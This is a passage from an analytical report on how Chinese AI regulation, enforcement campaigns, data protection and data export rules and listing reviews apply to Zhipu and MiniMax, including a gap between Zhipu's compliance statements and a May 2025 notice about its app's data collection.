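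*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, describes the companion measures as one layer of a wider framework. Another layer is the set of AI ethics review measures that ten departments put into force on 2 April 2026, following a draft in August 2025. The CAC has also consulted on rules for digital virtual humans, which could affect Xingye's characters.

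MiniMax's periodic reports can't yet show how it has complied with the CAC's final measures. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers a year that ended more than three months before the CAC issued them. The first half of 2026 ended two weeks before they took effect, so a report on that period could at most describe preparations. The 2026 annual report, due in 2027, will be the first to cover months in which Xingye had to follow the measures.

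### Enforcement in 2026

In February 2026 the authorities acted against 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in an operation against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). The violations included invented stories and impersonation of public figures. The authorities penalised the accounts that published the material, though they also ordered platforms to step up their inspections.

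A broader campaign began in April and also targeted companies that supply AI. Its first phase covered missing filings and registrations, weak moderation, AI data poisoning and poor labelling. On 6 July the CAC reported that it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and over 26,000 accounts. It said it had also removed more than 6 million items of illegal information, over 1,300 AI goods on sale and nine open-source datasets.

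The first phase of the 2025 campaign dealt with about 3,500 products, 3,700 accounts and 960,000 items, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025). The 2026 product count was about four times as high. Some of the increase probably came from growth in the number of AI products and a wider set of targets, so it doesn't prove that enforcement became four times as strict.

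The second phase turned to harmful uses such as false information, violent content, impersonation and harm to minors. A machine-written summary in OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives figures of 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps. These probably cover only the second phase, because a running total would include the 14,000 products from the first phase.

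The CAC's July announcement named both companies as examples of platforms meeting their responsibilities. It credited Zhipu with building a moderation model for several types of media, and MiniMax, under its Chinese name Xiyu, with blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software. The title of Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) describes the investigation as "involving" the two companies, along with Huawei, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so someone who reads only the title could easily mistake them for offenders.

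In August 2025, before MiniMax's listing, Shanghai's internet regulator told more than 110 companies, including MiniMax's operating company, to follow the labelling rules (MLex, 2025). This looks like a general reminder, since it went to so many companies and the rules were due to take effect within days. The authorities publicly faulted Zhipu Qingyan by name in May 2025, but for its collection of personal data rather than its labelling.

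## Training data, personal information and data sent abroad

Article 7 of the Interim Measures governs the data providers use for pre-training and fine-tuning. Providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources and must not infringe others' intellectual property. If the data includes personal information, they need the individual's consent or another legal basis. They must also take effective measures to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

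The April 2023 draft would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. Nobody can guarantee that billions of web pages are true, so the final text requires only that providers work to improve these qualities. The duties on intellectual property and personal information contain no such allowance, although a developer can't realistically ask permission for every page it collects.

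MiniMax writes in its risk chapter that its training data may include other people's text, video, images or audio "without all required third-party consent". MiniMax is warning of a possible breach of Article 7, not admitting one. The sentence begins "It is possible that" and identifies no dataset or owner, and any developer that trains on web data runs the same risk. Still, MiniMax could have written only that rights holders might claim their consent was necessary. The word "required" allows for cases in which consent was necessary and MiniMax didn't have it.

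Whether training on copyrighted works without permission breaches Article 7 depends largely on copyright law. China's Copyright Law lists uses that need no permission, such as private study and quotation, and training a commercial model isn't on the list. A developer can still argue that training isn't a use that copyright covers. MiniMax calls the legal position "still developing" and warns that if that argument fails, it may have to pay damages or licence fees, or remove the data and retrain its models.

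Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California in September 2025 over film characters in Hailuo AI's output. MiniMax denies the claim, MLex reported. In the worst case MiniMax describes, the claim could cost it US$75 million. The judge refused to dismiss the case in May 2026, according to MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026). The case arises under US law, so it doesn't test Article 7.

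Zhipu says in its prospectus that it trains its models' general abilities mainly on open data. It buys datasets for particular industries because good specialist material is scarce in public sources. Its contracts require vendors to confirm that they obtained the data lawfully and that it infringes nobody's rights, and to compensate Zhipu if this is untrue. Such a contract can shift the cost of a breach to the vendor, but it doesn't make the data lawful, and Article 7 places the duty to use lawful data on the provider.

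Zhipu also says it limits what it takes from public sources so that the data contains no sensitive or private personal information. But in its risk chapter it says it cannot guarantee that it can effectively filter or anonymise data from vendors and public sources, because of the "inherent limitations" of current technology. The two statements are compatible if the first describes what Zhipu tries to do rather than what it achieves.

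To improve data quality, Zhipu removes near-duplicate documents, filters out offensive language, broken markup and damaged code, and gives better sources more weight in training. Removing duplicates also makes the model less likely to memorise and repeat passages. These steps are relevant to Article 7, but most of them would not remove false statements from well-formatted text. The sampling in the security assessment would probably miss these statements too, because it checks for illegal and harmful content.

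### What the data laws add

Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. The law has no equivalent to the "legitimate interests" basis in European law. To train a model on personal data, a developer will usually need either consent or a rule that permits reasonable use of information that is already lawfully public. People can object to such use, and the company needs their consent if the use would significantly affect their rights. Using sensitive information, which includes health data and anything about a child under 14, generally requires separate consent.

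This law does not cover anonymised information, provided that nobody can identify the person or restore the original. Zhipu says in its prospectus that its vendors supply data after "anonymization or desensitization", but desensitisation can mean merely masking a name or number. The law still applies if someone could work out who the person is.

The Data Security Law classifies data by the harm that a leak or misuse could cause. Companies that hold "important data" must appoint someone responsible for it, assess the risks regularly and report to the authorities. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to protect their systems under a five-level grading scheme.

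The network data regulation, in force since January 2025, deals with AI training more directly, requiring generative AI providers to strengthen the security of training data and its processing. Companies that collect data with automated tools must assess the effect on the websites they visit, and may not break into those sites or disrupt them.

Another article requires a company to delete or anonymise personal information that its crawler unavoidably collects without consent. If this is technically too difficult, the company must stop doing anything with the data except storing and protecting it. The rule is easy to apply to a database but much harder to apply to a model that has already learned from the data, because the regulation doesn't define whether running the model counts as continuing to use the data.

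A company that handles the personal information of more than 10 million people takes on certain duties that otherwise apply to holders of important data, including naming a security officer. Since May 2025 it must also audit its compliance at least once every two years. These duties may apply to MiniMax because Talkie/Xingye has 20 million monthly users, although that figure includes users outside China.

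Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 direct authorities to punish breaches of that law's personal-information articles under other relevant laws, mainly the Personal Information Protection Law. For serious cases, the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (about US$7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Based on 2024 revenue, 5% would be about US$2.2 million for Zhipu and US$1.5 million for MiniMax, so the fixed limit is higher for both companies.

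### User data and training

Zhipu collects three kinds of data through its own apps: device information, basic details such as a mobile number, and the user's exchanges with the AI. The exchanges include prompts, uploaded documents, images and audio, as well as the model's answers. Zhipu says it tells users in advance what it collects and obtains their consent.

It is less clear whether Zhipu trains its models on these exchanges. Zhipu says in its prospectus that it uses the data solely to provide, maintain and improve its services, and "improve" could include training. It later lists the main purposes as registration, content generation and user safety, which don't obviously include training. Zhipu also says it removes personal and sensitive information from input data before training, and promises "reasonable efforts" within the limits of existing technology. None of these statements rules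 out training on users' conversations.

The distinction matters because TC260-003, the 2024 technical document on security assessments, directed providers that train on user inputs to let users opt out, and suggested placing the option no more than four taps from the main screen. Article 11 of the Interim Measures requires providers to protect inputs and usage records, and bans them from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping records that identify a user. The app's privacy policy and settings would therefore be better evidence of Zhipu's practice than the prospectus.

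MiniMax's Regulatory Overview summarises the duties to protect users' inputs and to answer requests for access, correction or deletion. These duties are heavy for Xingye, because users talking to a virtual companion may reveal an illness, a relationship or a sexual preference in conversation. The email address or phone number that MiniMax requests from Open Platform customers reveals very little, so its statement about those customers is a poor guide to how much it knows about the people who use its apps.

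Zhipu says it keeps personal information for the shortest time necessary, and online transaction records for at least three years, as the law requires. It deletes or anonymises personal information when a user closes an account or asks for deletion. The prospectus doesn't explain what happens if a model has already been trained on that information.

Zhipu also lists security certificates. Its core systems have Level III certification under the Cybersecurity Law's grading scheme. It has certificates for data management and for assessing the impact of its work on personal information, and two under the international standards ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) and ISO/IEC 27701 (privacy management). The prospectus cites the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, which a 2022 edition replaced. Companies had until the end of October 2025, two months before the prospectus came out, to move to the new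 edition. Zhipu may have done so and left the old name in the text, but an investor would want to see the current certificate.

Certificates of this kind cover management systems and technical safeguards, so a company can hold all of them and still collect more data than its users agreed to.

### When the customer runs the model

With on-premise deployment, the model and the data stay on the customer's servers. Zhipu says it looks at this data only with the customer's consent and only for maintenance, which includes fine-tuning the model. It says it doesn't download the data or send it elsewhere. With cloud deployment, Zhipu processes the conversations between its AI and the customer's users under a service agreement.

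The word "processor" has different meanings in Chinese law and in Zhipu's listing document. Under Chinese law, a "personal information processor" decides why and how to use the data, like a "controller" in European law. Zhipu uses "data processor" in the European sense, for a company that follows a client's instructions. It says it plays this role for two mobile apps that it supports on behalf of clients, where it obtains consent directly from the apps' users. Under Chinese law, Zhipu would be the "entrusted party" in this role. It would have to keep to the agreed purpose and return or delete the data when the contract ends, while the client would remain mainly responsible to the people concerned.

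If a hospital runs Zhipu's model on its own servers, the hospital has to justify its use of patients' records and answer requests to delete them. Zhipu's responsibility grows if its engineers see those records while fine-tuning the model. Most of Zhipu's revenue comes from on-premise work, so much of the personal data its models handle may never enter Zhipu's systems. Zhipu remains responsible under Article 7 for the data it originally used to train the model, as long as the model also powers a public service.

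### Sending data abroad

The CAC's data export assessment applies to companies that send certain data out of mainland China. Companies exporting smaller volumes of personal information can use a lighter procedure, either a standard contract or certification. Rules issued in March 2024 raised the volume thresholds and added exemptions. Companies measure volume by counting the people whose data they have exported since 1 January of the current year.

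| Data sent abroad | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Any important data | CAC assessment of data exports |
| Personal information of 1 million people or more, or sensitive information of 10,000 or more | CAC assessment of data exports |
| Personal information of 100,000 to just under 1 million people, or sensitive information of fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract filed with the CAC, or certification |
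| Personal information of fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive | None of these procedures |

Operators of critical information infrastructure need the assessment however little data they export. Some transfers are exempt whatever their size, such as those necessary to perform a contract with the individual. Letting staff abroad view data stored on a server in China also counts as an export.

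Zhipu stores personal information from its Chinese operations in China. An overseas subsidiary runs the website Z.ai and stores its users' personal information in Singapore. The subsidiary has sent some data to Zhipu's Chinese companies for processing, mainly anonymous technical details such as device type, browser version and session length. Zhipu's PRC legal adviser considers this outside China's data export rules, because the Chinese companies didn't send any personal information of people in China, or any important data, abroad in the process.

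The law is harder to apply to people in mainland China who sign up to Z.ai, because their data can go straight to Singapore. Chinese privacy law covers services abroad that target people in China or analyse their behaviour. Zhipu argues that Z.ai does neither. The site is in English, doesn't require a Chinese phone number or identity card, and has no feature that selects users by location. On this basis, the PRC legal adviser concluded that Zhipu doesn't need the data export assessment, a standard contract or certification.

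This is a reasonable argument if few people in China use the site. But Zhipu bases its view partly on "the user information identifiable to us", and because the site doesn't ask for Chinese identifiers, Zhipu has limited information about how many of its users are in China. The question has also become more important since the listing, because Z.ai earned no revenue in the period the prospectus covers and Zhipu has since renamed the whole company after it.

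MiniMax has more reason to keep domestic and overseas data apart, because it runs Xingye for China and Talkie for other markets. Its Regulatory Overview lists an exemption for personal information that a company collects abroad, processes in China and sends out again. The exemption applies only if the company doesn't mix in important data or personal information from inside China. MiniMax could therefore process Talkie's data in Shanghai and send it back abroad without an export procedure, but it could lose the exemption if it pooled that data with Xingye's. The overview only summarises the law, so it isn't evidence of how MiniMax's systems separate the two apps' data.

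Sending data out of China would be more troublesome. If MiniMax let an overseas team study Xingye conversations, it could easily reach the 10,000-person threshold for sensitive information, long before it reached the 1-million-person threshold for other personal information.

### Cybersecurity review and a Hong Kong listing

The cybersecurity review is separate from the assessment of data exports. It examines risks to national security and can apply even if a company sends no data abroad. China tightened the rules in 2021, after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York. An online platform that holds the personal information of more than 1 million users must now apply for review before it lists abroad. Reviewers consider, among other risks, whether a foreign government could gain influence over the data through the listing.

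Both companies listed in Hong Kong, which counts as "abroad" under some Chinese rules but not others. The cybersecurity review rules use the term *guowai* (in a foreign country), while the overseas listing rules use *jingwai* (outside the mainland's border), which includes Hong Kong. A Hong Kong listing can therefore require a filing with the securities regulator without triggering the automatic cybersecurity review. A 2021 draft of the network data regulation would have separately required a review of Hong Kong listings that could affect national security, but the final text dropped that requirement.

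Zhipu relies on its PRC legal adviser's conclusion that listing in Hong Kong is not listing abroad. This argument does not depend on how many users Zhipu has. Zhipu also says that no authority had told it that it operates critical information infrastructure. Operators of such infrastructure could need a review when they buy network products. Zhipu still warns that the authorities could start a review themselves if they believed its products or data affected national security.

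MiniMax's Regulatory Overview repeats the rule for companies that "plan to go public abroad" but doesn't discuss Hong Kong in that paragraph. The interpretation given by Zhipu's adviser should apply to MiniMax too, even though MiniMax's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, because the test concerns the place of listing. If MiniMax later sought a listing in New York, its number of users in China would determine whether the rule applied.

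### The May 2025 notice

Zhipu's prospectus says its use of data "does not exceed the scope authorized by users". According to MLex's *Chinese AI startup Kimi, Zhipu among 35 apps cited for data-protection violations* (2025), a centre affiliated with China's public security authorities had already reported in May 2025 that Zhipu's app collected data beyond what users authorised. The centre also found that Kimi, a rival chatbot, had collected information with no direct link to its functions. A machine-written summary in OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025) identifies the app as Zhipu Qingyan and says the centre detected the violations between 16 April and 15 May on Yingyongbao, an app store.

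The May notice falls within the period that Zhipu's compliance statement covers. Zhipu says it had no "material administrative penalties, mandatory rectifications or other sanctions" over cybersecurity or data protection. It also says it faced no pending or threatened investigation or warning, and had no material data leaks or claims. Its directors and its PRC legal adviser concluded that it complied with Chinese data law "in all material respects". Neither this passage nor Zhipu's warning about data protection mentions the notice.

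Zhipu can probably defend the statement as worded. Publicly naming an app isn't a fine on its owner, and a warning is no longer pending once the company has fixed the problem. Zhipu could also argue that a finding about one of 35 apps wasn't material to a company that earned most of its revenue from on-premise deployment. The sentence about users' authorisation is in the present tense and concerns the use of data, while the notice concerned its collection months earlier.

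Even so, the omission makes the account less informative. Zhipu says it tests its apps and reviews their privacy compliance before launch and before major updates. The notice suggests that these checks missed something or that Zhipu didn't act on what they found, but an investor who relied on the compliance passage would have had no reason to suspect either.

The companies' first annual reporting after the listings is of limited help with such questions. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* presents audited financial results, but a financial audit doesn't test what data an app collects. MiniMax's annual report names Somerley Capital as its "compliance advisor", but this is a role under Hong Kong's listing rules and has little to do with Chinese data law. The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect the day after both companies' financial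 year ended, so the first half of 2026 is the earliest reporting period it covers.

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports are more relevant, because Hong Kong's reporting code covers privacy. Companies are expected to describe their policies for protecting consumers' data and how they carry out and monitor those policies. Zhipu's first ESG report is therefore the natural place to explain why Zhipu Qingyan collected more data than its users had allowed and what Zhipu changed afterwards. The code doesn't specifically require companies to list every public notice that names one of their apps, so the report could describe Zhipu's privacy policies in general terms without explaining the May finding.
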